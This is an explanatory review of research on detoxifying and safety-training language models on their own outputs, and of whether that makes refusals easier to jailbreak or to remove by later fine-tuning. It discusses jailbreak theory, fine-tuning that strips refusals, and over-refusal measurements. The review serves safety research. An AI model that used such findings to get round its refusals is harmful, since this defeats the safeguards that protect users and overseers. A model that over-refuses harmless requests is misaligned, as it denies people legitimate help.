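# Does detoxifying a language model on its own generated text make it easier to jailbreak or to undo?

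## Detoxification on self-generated data, and two ways it can fail

Detoxification is training that lowers how often a language model produces toxic or otherwise harmful text. Toxic text is rude, hateful or abusive, and researchers usually measure toxicity with a classifier that scores a passage from 0 to 1. The training data can come from people, from a second model, or from the model being detoxified. In the last case, the model generates text, a filter removes the harmful part, and developers train the model on the rest. This saves people from writing thousands of answers by hand, but the resulting model may be easier to break than one trained on data that people wrote, chose or labelled. Someone could find a prompt that gets past the training, or further training could remove the good behaviour.

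### From cleaner text to refusals

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, so a model that predicts it well will also predict abuse. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used GPT-4o to label three million web pages, with a broad definition of toxicity that includes sexual content, self-harm and crime as well as hate. It classed 4.1% of pages as toxic in Common Crawl, the raw web archive behind many training sets. The share was 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two corpora that had already been filtered.

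Shares of that size are enough for a model to produce toxic text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave five early models the first halves of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of harmless openings and 88% of toxic ones. The scores came from Perspective API, long the standard toxicity classifier, which Google's Jigsaw unit will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Model size makes little difference. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, found nearly equal toxicity in models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters trained on the same corpus. Newer pretrained models still have the problem. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*,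 six open models from 2024 produced toxic continuations of toxic openings about 76% of the time.

The first remedies aimed to make a model's continuations of text less toxic. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents, which cut the figure for harmless openings from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of swearwords without further training only cut it to 43%.

With chat assistants, the aim widened from avoiding toxic language to avoiding harmful content, because a polite, well-organised guide to committing fraud is harmful even though it contains no rude words. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for helpfulness alone does not make a model safe. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned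 LLaMAs*, found several popular instruction-following models highly unsafe, and made a LLaMA model substantially safer by adding 3% of safety examples to its training data. Safety training now commonly means fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

The older and newer aims overlap. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports fewer toxic outputs from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B than from the base model. But the aims are still different, and low toxicity in continuations is weak evidence that a chat model will refuse to help with a crime.

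### Prompt, generate, filter, fine-tune

The procedure has four steps. Wang and colleagues described them for text continuations and called the method SGEAT. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same steps to chat models that reason at length before they answer. An invented example shows how the steps fit together.

1. **Prompt.** Developers collect requests, some harmful and some harmless. Suppose one asks for a cruel joke about a classmate's stutter, to post in a group chat.
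2. **Generate.** A frozen copy of the model answers the request four times. Two answers contain the joke, one is a flat refusal, and one declines but offers help with settling the quarrel.
3. **Filter.** A safety filter, which is a separate classifier, checks each answer. It rejects both jokes and passes both refusals.
4. **Fine-tune.** Developers train the model to give the surviving answers when it meets that request.

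Real models often comply with a harmful request every time, so the filter has no refusals to keep. Lee and colleagues therefore add an instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. They remove the instruction before training the model on its own refusals, so it learns to refuse without being told to. They put harmless requests through the same steps without the instruction, to preserve ordinary helpfulness.

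The instruction matters a good deal. To test this, Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per request without it and kept only the requests for which all five passed the filter. This tends to select requests the model already handles well, and training on them did not help. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the average of three harmful-answer rates and one needless-refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3% without the instruction and fell to 4.5% with it.

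A drawback of filtering is that requests with no acceptable answer drop out of the training set. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured this loss for about 40,000 requests for political manipulation. With one attempt per request, 19.88% produced no usable refusal, and these may well be the requests on which the model most needs training. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions cut the loss to 0.20%.

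### Who wrote the data

A training example consists of a prompt, a response and a verdict on the response, and each part can come from the model itself, another model or people. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates who generates the responses from who labels them. The usual names blur this distinction, because a dataset can be both "self-generated", which describes the responses, and "human-curated", which often describes only the labels.

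Titles are also a poor guide to who wrote the data. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of "human preference", but language models wrote more than three quarters of its prompts and all of its responses. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is known for removing human labels of harm, but people wrote 42,496 of its 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a language model wrote the rest. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) took 40,961 harmful requests that others had collected, had a larger model answer them, and selected 1,000 examples through automatic grading and balancing. The larger model is a teacher, meaning a different model whose responses serve as training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also combines existing prompts, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, with refusals by another model, GPT-4o.

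| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels or filter | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Crowdworkers | A language model | Crowdworkers | Bai and colleagues |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | 23% from people, 77% from a language model | The model itself, in revised drafts | The model's own critiques, based on written principles | Bai and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 77.6% from two language models | Alpaca models | People and AI jointly | Ji and colleagues |
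| STAR-1 | 18 existing sets, both human-written and machine-made | DeepSeek-R1, as teacher | GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues |
| ThinkSafe | The SafeChain dataset | The model itself | Llama-Guard-3 | Lee and colleagues |
| Safety for Whom?, single-attempt harmful part | An automated pipeline | The model itself | WildGuard | López-Ávila and colleagues |

### Two training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given example responses. It minimizes −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to response y given prompt x. SFT uses only good examples, so in the invented case it would train on the two refusals and leave out the jokes.

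Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the bad answers to use. It trains on pairs, each with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The loss, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\bigr)\right]
$$

Here ρ(y) is the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy, normally the model after SFT. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and the expectation averages over all pairs. The loss falls when the ratio for the chosen response rises relative to the ratio for the rejected one.

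With β = 0.1, the kind refusal as y_w and the joke as y_l, both ratios start at 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the joke, the loss drops to about 0.626. The loss depends only on the gap between the logarithms of the two ratios, so it can also fall while the refusal becomes less likely, provided the joke's probability falls by a larger factor.

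In the original DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both responses and people pick the better one, so the data is both self-generated and human-labelled. In practice, though, developers often reuse public datasets written by other models.

Either method can update every weight in the model or only a few. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to each layer.

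### Jailbreaks and later fine-tuning

A jailbreak prompt is worded to get a harmful answer that the model would otherwise refuse to give. People write some by hand, language models write others, and search algorithms find others by optimising the wording. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model text. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so other users still get the same model.

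Later fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which changes the behaviour that every user of the new version sees. Someone may deliberately train an open model on harmful examples to remove its refusals, but a company can also weaken refusals by accident when it adapts a model to its customer-service records. Lee and colleagues start from this problem, noting that fine-tuning after the initial safety training can degrade a model's guardrails. Durability means how well safety behaviour survives such training.

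A model can resist one kind of failure and not the other. Resistance to jailbreaks depends on how the model answers all possible prompts with its current weights, while durability depends on how it answers after further training changes them. Two models that answer every prompt identically could still behave differently after the same hundred steps of further training, because different weights can produce the same outputs. Conversely, a model might keep refusing plain requests through several rounds of retraining, even though one odd phrasing jailbreaks it the whole time. Good results on jailbreak prompts therefore cannot replace a fine-tuning test.

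### How researchers score safety

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that yield an answer judged harmful. The rate depends on how answers are judged. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 100 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a successful attack, so an answer that gave partial help did not count.

The harmful-response rate is the share of sampled answers that a safety classifier flags as unsafe. It is close to ASR when each prompt gets one answer, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, but the two can differ widely when each prompt gets many. If a model gives ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and 30 of those prompts get one harmful answer each, the harmful-response rate is 3%, while an ASR that counts a prompt as a success if any of its answers is harmful is 30%.

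A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on both measures, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, has to be measured separately. A common test is XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain words or topics that look dangerous. One of López-Ávila and colleagues' models cut its average harmful-response rate on three benchmarks from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to cues in the training prompts. The model learns to refuse prompts with certain wording, and some of that wording also occurs in harmless questions.

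### What a fair comparison needs

Testing whether self-generated responses make a model more fragile requires changing only the source of the responses while keeping the starting model, prompts, amount of data and training method the same. Published comparisons seldom control all of these. Lee and colleagues kept each rival method's original training settings, and the rivals' datasets range from STAR-1's 1,000 examples to SafeChain's 40,000. Their comparison with SafeChain is better controlled because both methods use the same prompts.

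López-Ávila and colleagues took about 5,000 harmless prompts and replaced an outside model's responses with responses from the model being trained. Over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. However, only the new responses had been filtered for compliance, so the improvement could come from the change of source, the filtering, or both.

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison by using the same 10,000 prompts and the same DPO training for every source of responses in their safety tests. But the labelling method changed along with the responses, because a reward model (a model that scores answers) picked the chosen and rejected responses in the self-generated pairs, while people picked them in the human-labelled pairs.

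A test of durability must also put both models through the same further fine-tuning and measure harmful responses and over-refusal before and after, because a model that started out safer may still be safer at the end even if it lost more of its safety.

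## What theory predicts about training on a model's own outputs

A model already had some chance of writing any refusal it generated, so training on that refusal should change the model less than training on one from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues proved a version of this idea for ThinkSafe. However, their proof concerns distance from the original model, and a model can move far from its starting point without becoming any harder to break.

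### The closest target that passes the filter

The proof measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions r and p over the possible responses y to one prompt, the definition is:

$$
\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_y r(y)\,\ln\frac{r(y)}{p(y)}
$$

The divergence is zero when r and p are identical, and it grows as r puts more probability on responses that are rare under p. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. KL(r‖p) usually differs from KL(p‖r).

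Let p be the original model's distribution, and let α be the share of its responses that the safety filter accepts. Throwing out the rejected responses and rescaling the rest gives the model's own filtered distribution, p⁺(y) = p(y)/α. Now take any distribution r that contains only accepted responses, such as a teacher's answers after filtering. Every accepted response satisfies p(y) = α p⁺(y), so:

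$$
\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = \sum_y r(y)\,\ln\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,p^{+}(y)} = -\ln\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})
$$

The term −ln α is the part of the divergence that comes from excluding rejected responses, and it is the same for every r. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals p⁺, the model's own filtered distribution. So p⁺ is closer to the original model than any other distribution that passes the filter.

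Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a classmate's stutter. The original model complies with probability 0.90 and otherwise refuses, either kindly or flatly. A teacher refuses, usually flatly.

| Response | Original model | Own filtered target | Teacher's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the joke | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind refusal | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Flat refusal | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| KL from the original model (nats) | 0 | 2.30 | 3.13 |

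The filter accepts a tenth of the model's responses, so when supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses begins, the expected loss is −ln 0.10 = ln 10 = 2.30 nats above its minimum. With the teacher's target, the expected loss starts 3.13 nats above its minimum. Removing the joke accounts for the same 2.30 nats, and reversing the model's preference between the two refusals adds 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83.

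The extra 0.83 nats does not depend on who wrote the refusals, since the figure would also be 2.30 nats for a teacher or a team of human writers that favoured the kind refusal four to one.

### When a teacher can be closer

The lemma covers sampling from the model as it stands. On harmful requests, ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse changes the mix of refusals as well as their number. Lee and colleagues therefore also proved a theorem that takes the instruction into account. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts. G_b and G_h are the teacher's average excess over the model's own filtered distribution on harmless (benign) and harmful prompts, like the 0.83 above, and H is the average excess that the instruction causes. The average KL of the teacher's targets minus that of ThinkSafe's targets is then:

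$$
\mathcal{K}_{\mathrm{teacher}} - \mathcal{K}_{\mathrm{self}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H)
$$

On harmless prompts, self-generation always does at least as well as the teacher. On harmful prompts, either can do better, as the joke example shows. Suppose the instruction raises the total probability of refusal from 0.10 to 0.90 and splits it evenly between the flat and kind refusals. The filtered target is then (0.5, 0.5), with an excess of 0.22 nats, compared with 0.83 for the teacher. But if the instruction makes the flat refusal nine times as likely as the kind one, as a blunt order to refuse plausibly could, the excess is 1.15 nats and the teacher is closer on this prompt.

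The filter accepts 90% of responses in both cases, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence that the instruction left the mix of refusals unchanged. How much the mix changes depends on how unevenly the instruction multiplies the probabilities of the acceptable responses. The theorem caps H at the average of ln(1 + V), where V is the variance of those multipliers divided by the square of their mean. In the even split, the kind refusal becomes 5.6 times as likely and the flat one 22.5 times as likely, which gives V = 0.56 and a cap of 0.45 nats.

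Lee and colleagues checked this indirectly by measuring perplexity, which is low when text is predictable to a model. Qwen3-1.7B's perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's. This fits the theory, but repetitive text also has low perplexity, regardless of its source.

### Preserved abilities or preserved harm

If the filter accepts 99% of a model's answers to harmless questions, removing the other 1% can change the average accuracy of the target by at most one percentage point. More generally, Lee and colleagues showed that filtering changes the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 1 − α, where α is the fraction of answers accepted. Imperfect training can add up to √(δ/2), where δ is the KL divergence from the target to the trained model, so a δ of only 0.02 nats allows a further change of ten percentage points. The model should still keep most of its abilities,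 and one might hope that a change that disturbs little else will also last.

However, a model that has barely changed may still have everything it needs to write the joke and have learned only a shallow tendency to refuse. A clever prompt could get around that tendency, and a little further training could remove it. On this view, the teacher's larger KL would be a benefit, because it would show that training had changed the model more deeply.

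The example does not support that last step. Real training never brings the joke's probability to exactly zero, so suppose one model trained on its own refusals and another trained on the teacher's both still write the joke 1% of the time. Each splits the remaining 99% between the two refusals in the same proportions as its training target. The first model's KL from the original model is then 2.22 nats and the second's is 3.05, but they comply equally often. To restore compliance to 90%, an attacker has to shift either model's output distribution by at least 3.82 nats, so the second model's extra distance from the original reflects a different style of refusal and adds no protection.

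KL divergence from the original model is a poor measure of jailbreak resistance because it is averaged over the training prompts, and two models that match on those prompts can differ on an unusual phrasing absent from the training data. It is also a poor measure of how hard the detoxification is to undo, because output probabilities don't determine how the weights respond to new training data.

The theory also does not predict that training on self-generated data makes a model safer on the training prompts than training on a teacher's filtered answers. Lee and colleagues showed that a trained model gives responses the filter would reject at most 1 − e^(−δ) of the time, or about 9.5% when δ is 0.1 nats. The same limit holds for a model trained on a teacher's filtered answers. A gap could appear only if training fitted one target better than the other, or if the filter made different mistakes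 on the two sets of answers.

### Why some prompt may always work

For jailbreaks the relevant theory concerns how prompts change a model's behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, alignment training that makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it leaves some prompt that brings it back. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume the following:

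- The model's distribution over text is a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight w above zero, and a well-behaved component with weight 1 − w.
- The bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- Text from the bad component remains recognisable. Each further sentence drawn from it is more probable under the bad component than under the good one, by more than d nats on average, however long the text already is.

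Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is:

$$
n = \frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)
$$

The proof works like Bayesian updating. Each sentence of a prompt written in the style of the bad component is evidence that the text comes from that component, and multiplies the odds in its favour by roughly e^d, so a few sentences can outweigh even a tiny starting weight w. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/w) at 18 to 30 and d at 5 to 20. With ln(1/w) = 20, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence.

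Wolf and colleagues also tried the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a model's true components, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the badly behaved component. Prompts sampled from the copy drew the chat model towards the same behaviour, and the length needed was close to their theoretical estimate of three sentences. The estimate of d was about five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained model. They conjecture that this may mean alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

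How far the result applies depends on the second and third assumptions. A language model gives every possible string a nonzero probability, so training can't remove a harmful answer completely. But the proof assumes something much stronger, a component that keeps producing harmful text after every prompt. If training broke up that component, the proof would no longer apply.

The formula does not include the source of the training data. Self-generated refusals would make jailbreaks easier if they left a larger w or a larger d than human-written ones, but the theory gives no reason to expect either. The theory also assumes fixed model weights, so it makes no prediction about later fine-tuning.

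### Forgetting and fresh samples

Detoxification may erase some of a model's abilities, and later fine-tuning may erase the detoxification. Most research on forgetting trains a model on a new task and then tests it on old ones, so it applies to both stages, with detoxification as the new task in the first and the old task in the second.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the best evidence that a small KL protects old abilities. It compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat answers that scored well. Models trained with reinforcement learning lost less of their old abilities at the same level of performance on the new task. The paper's explanation starts from the same lemma as ThinkSafe's, that keeping only the correct samples from a distribution gives the closest distribution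 that is always correct. Repeating that step as the model changes should lead to a model close to the original.

To test this, they trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different sets of labels were equally accurate. How much the network forgot about clothing followed a single curve when plotted against KL, with an R² of 0.96, so the curve accounted for 96% of the variation. In language models, R² was 0.71. They also worked out which fully accurate labels had the smallest KL, and a network given ordinary supervised training on those labels forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This experiment is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changed the target directly.

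But Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor of forgetting is KL(original‖trained), the reverse of the order in ThinkSafe's lemma, and the order matters a lot in the joke example. For the two models that still comply 1% of the time, the reversed KL is 3.82 nats with the model's own refusals and 3.90 with the teacher's. The gap shrinks from 0.83 to 0.08 because the average now uses the original model's probabilities, and the original model seldom refuses. In the digit experiment, the lemma's order predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, so the mismatch doesn't invalidate the lemma, but the lemma may exaggerate the benefit on harmful prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can explain mechanistically why a larger KL on the new task damages old abilities.

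A more serious problem with generating a dataset only once is that it matches the model less and less as training changes the model. Data is on-policy when the current model generates it. ThinkSafe's responses all come from a frozen copy of the starting model, so they become less on-policy with every training step, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested how much forgetting depends on whether a model trains on freshly generated outputs. They trained Llama and Qwen models on three tasks, using correct answers from a larger teacher, correct answers from the starting model, or reinforcement learning, which uses new answers generated during training. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety datasets. When Llama-3.2-1B learned to follow instructions, the drop was 26.2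 points with the teacher's answers and 6.9 with its own. When it learned general-knowledge questions, the drop was smaller with the teacher's answers (28.9 points) than with its own (34.6). Across the two smallest models and three tasks, a model's own answers caused less forgetting than the teacher's in three of six cases. With reinforcement learning, the drop for those models was never more than 1.6 points.

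Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. So the protection seems to come from fresh samples, with little from a dataset that a model wrote once before training. Chen and colleagues also found only a moderate correlation (0.52) between KL and forgetting. When they compared the two supervised methods, a larger KL did not reliably go with more forgetting.

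Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a separate drawback of training on a teacher's text. The student learns to continue text that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, its output drifts further and further from its training data. The problem is worst for long answers, so it should affect reasoning models more than models that give one-line refusals.

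Training on fresh samples does not always preserve a model's abilities either. In self-distillation, one copy of a model is given extra material, such as a worked solution, and teaches a copy without it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained models this way on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, the model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, then fell to 34.4% by the end. Its tool-use score finished at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. A model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method finished above the original model in every category. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* likewise reports relative drops of up to 17% in reasoning models' accuracy on competition mathematics.

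Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the additional context given to the teacher. They proved that this context generally makes the teacher pull the student further from the original model than success at the task requires. ThinkSafe's instruction to refuse is also additional context, and H in its theorem measures a similar excess. But ThinkSafe also differs in that it filters complete answers and trains on them offline, so the losses on mathematics don't directly apply to it.

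### When refusals are the old behaviour

For durability, the refusals are the old behaviour and the later training data is the new. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a simplified model that mixes one old and one new behaviour, with weight m on the old. If the two never produce the same output and all the training data is new, the supervised loss is:

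$$
L(m) = \ln\frac{1}{1-m} + \text{constant}
$$

The loss is lowest when m, the weight on the old behaviour, is 0, so training removes that behaviour completely, even if the model had learned it perfectly. Overlap between the old and new behaviours slows the decline, but m still falls to 0. If a share λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the loss is lowest at m = λ, so making old examples 5% of the data preserves a weight of 5%.

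If a company fine-tunes a detoxified model on its customer-service records, this result implies that refusals will fade unless some of the training data contains them. Who wrote the original refusals could matter only if it changed how much they overlap with the new data. This prediction is too pessimistic for most real cases because the simplified model has no prompts, whereas a real model can learn new answers to customers' questions and still refuse harmful requests. The analysis also describes the end point of long training, and a short round of fine-tuning may stop well before it.

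*RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* lead to a similar conclusion about durability. If their findings carry over to refusals, later training is less likely to remove the refusals when it stays close to the detoxified model or uses fresh samples from it. The person doing that training controls both conditions, and someone who wants to remove the refusals will avoid them.

The table gives the predictions for two models that differ only in who wrote their refusals.

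| Theory | Jailbreak prompts | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL lemma and theorem (Lee and colleagues) | No prediction beyond the training prompts | No prediction |
| Informal argument that a small change leaves harm in place | Self-generated data is more fragile | Self-generated data is easier to undo |
| Limits of alignment (Wolf and colleagues) | Some prompt works for both models if the assumptions hold; its length depends on w and d | No prediction, because the weights are fixed |
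| KL and forgetting (Shenfeld and colleagues) | No prediction | Refusals last longer if the later training causes a small KL; their source has no direct effect |
| Fresh samples (Chen and colleagues) | No prediction | Refusals last longer if the later training uses fresh samples from the current model |
| Self-distillation with added context (Wang and colleagues) | No prediction | Refusals may fade even if the later training uses the model's own samples |
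| Mixture of old and new behaviour (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan) | No prediction | Refusals from either source eventually fade unless the later data includes some |

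## Toxicity benchmarks on models trained on their own text

Wang and colleagues introduced detoxification on self-generated text in 2022 with SGEAT (self-generation enabled domain-adaptive training). They used pretrained models that only continue text, so their results are not evidence about jailbreaks of chat assistants. But their benchmark includes thousands of openings that are already abusive, which can be used to check how well the training works when a toxic continuation is likely.

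### The SGEAT experiment

Wang and colleagues detoxified five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Each model wrote 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Perspective API scored the documents, and the model then trained on the cleaner half. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of starting the documents:

- In the standard version the model gets no prompt and writes whatever it likes.
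- In the heuristic version it continues a hand-written lead-in, such as a statement that the following text is kind and respectful.
- In the augmented version, Wang and colleagues take the cleanest quarter of the freely written documents, cut each in half, and have the model write four new endings for each of the 25,000 first halves.

They used the augmented version at the other sizes, and it is the one meant below unless another is named.

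Wang and colleagues mainly compared SGEAT with domain-adaptive training on filtered web text, a method Gehman and colleagues had tried on GPT-2. They kept the least toxic 2% of 7.5 million web documents, or 150,000, three times as many as SGEAT uses. They used Perspective API to filter both the human-written web text and the model's own documents, so the comparison isolates the effect of authorship fairly well, although the two sets also differ in size and in how strictly they were filtered.

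Wang and colleagues tested the results on RealToxicityPrompts. To build it, Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 web sentences from each of four bands of toxicity and used the first halves as prompts. About 22,000 of them are toxic, meaning that they score at least 0.5, and about 77,000 are not. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. If t(y) is the toxicity score of a continuation, the worst score for prompt x is:

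$$
M(x) = \max_{i=1,\dots,25} t(y_i)
$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the average of M(x) over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which M(x) is at least 0.5. A prompt counts if just one of its 25 continuations is toxic, so toxicity probability can be far higher than the share of continuations that are toxic. If every continuation independently had the same chance q of being toxic, toxicity probability would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, and a q of 2.7% would make it about 50%.

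### Toxic openings as a mild stress test

For the opening "I've got an addition that is", the worst of the untreated 530-billion-parameter model's 25 continuations was a sexual advertisement. After SGEAT, the worst was "suitable for every room of your home." The training helped much less with an opening in which the speaker objects to being called a racist. The highest toxicity score for that opening fell only from 0.89 to 0.72, and the detoxified model still used a slur.

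These openings were not written to break a model, so even the toxic ones are far milder than a jailbreak. SGEAT still reduced toxicity much less on the toxic openings. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, it cut toxicity probability from 51% to 26% on non-toxic openings, but only from 90% to 77% on toxic ones. Training on filtered web text lowered the figures to 33% and 79%. Self-generated text therefore did better by 7 points on non-toxic openings and 2 points on toxic ones, and the pattern is similar at every model size.

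| Parameters | Non-toxic: untreated | Non-toxic: web text | Non-toxic: own text | Toxic: untreated | Toxic: web text | Toxic: own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48% | 28% | 19% | 88% | 72% | 69% |
| 357 million | 49% | 33% | 24% | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| 1.3 billion | 51% | 33% | 26% | 90% | 79% | 77% |
| 8.3 billion | 50% | 35% | 28% | 89% | 79% | 76% |
| 530 billion | 51% | 39% | 32% | 88% | 82% | 80% |

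Part of the shrinkage comes from the metric. Almost any model will produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries at a toxic opening, which makes the differences between models look smaller. If we assume for simplicity that all openings of the same type are equally likely to get a toxic continuation, the 1.3-billion-parameter figures imply that 1.2% of continuations of non-toxic openings are toxic after training on the model's own text, and 1.6% after training on web text. For toxic openings, the rates are 5.7% and 6.1%. The gap is about 0.4 percentage points in both cases, but the relative reduction shrinks from a quarter to about 6%.

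A lead of one to three points is also small compared with the variation between experiments. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on filtered web text, toxicity probability on toxic openings fell from 88% to 59%. With the same method, it was still 72% for Wang and colleagues' smallest model, which is about the same size. Different pretraining data and changes to Perspective API may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also did not report how much their results vary between repeated training runs.

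The standard version of SGEAT scored 28% on non-toxic openings and 75% on toxic ones (lower is better), so its lead over web text shrank only from 5 points to 4. The heuristic version scored 31% and 85%, beating web text by 2 points on non-toxic openings but losing to it by 6 on toxic ones. Of all Wang and colleagues' results, this is the closest to the suspected failure, in which self-generated data looks better on ordinary prompts but turns out weaker on difficult ones.

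The likely cause is that the heuristic documents were too similar, since they all continued the same lead-in. They scored 0.22 on a measure of how many four-token sequences are distinct, compared with 0.83 for the standard version and 0.85 for web text. Wang and colleagues also found that very clean training text is not enough if it covers little of what the model might write. When they had the model write endings for only their least toxic opening, the resulting documents had an average toxicity of 0.0004, far below any other training set. The model trained on them still had a toxicity probability of 44% on non-toxic openings and 83% on toxic ones.

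In *CMD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) independently applied SGEAT to GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters). Toxicity probability fell by a third on non-toxic openings, from 25.6% to 17.2%, and by about a sixth on toxic ones, from 80.5% to 68.0%. But expected maximum toxicity on toxic openings rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.73.

Tang and colleagues' own method suggests that SGEAT's weakness lies in what its documents cover. Those documents start from nothing or from clean text, so the model never sees how to continue an abusive opening. Tang and colleagues trained models on examples that first rewrite the toxic part of an opening and then continue the cleaned version. They used other models for the rewrites, had the model itself write several continuations, and kept the one that Perspective API scored as least toxic. With this training, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability on toxic openings fell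 to 17.0%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, it fell from 74.5% to 9.5%. Training on a model's own continuations can therefore work well on toxic openings, at least when the model learns to clean up the opening first. An attacker would presumably look for openings that the model fails to clean.

### Why a model's own text worked better than web text

Wang and colleagues' main explanation is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. A model ordinarily trains by continuing other people's text, but in use it continues its own. Training on self-generated documents removes the mismatch. Wang and colleagues add that these documents lie where the model puts most of its probability, so training acts on what the model is likely to write.

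In one of two tests of the explanation, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's own documents were more predictable to it than web text, with a perplexity of 5.98 compared with 7.93. Any text sampled from the model would be expected to show this, so the result confirms the premise but not the effect on toxicity.

In the other, more informative test, Wang and colleagues trained the 126-million-parameter model on documents generated by the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.56 to 0.41, compared with 0.39 after training on the small model's own documents and 0.44 after training on filtered web text. The improvement over web text was three fifths as large with the larger model's documents as with the small model's own. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using model-written text of any kind, and only a small part from using the model's own.

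How models choose tokens could account for some of the rest. Wang and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step discards the tail of least likely tokens and samples from those that make up the top 90% of the probability. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) found that on ordinary story prompts, most toxic tokens are in the discarded tail. With GPT-2 Large, toxicity began to rise only when the cut-off reached 90%. A model trained on text without that tail should learn to give those tokens less probability, whoever wrote the text. This would favour model-written documents over web pages, which have no such cut-off.

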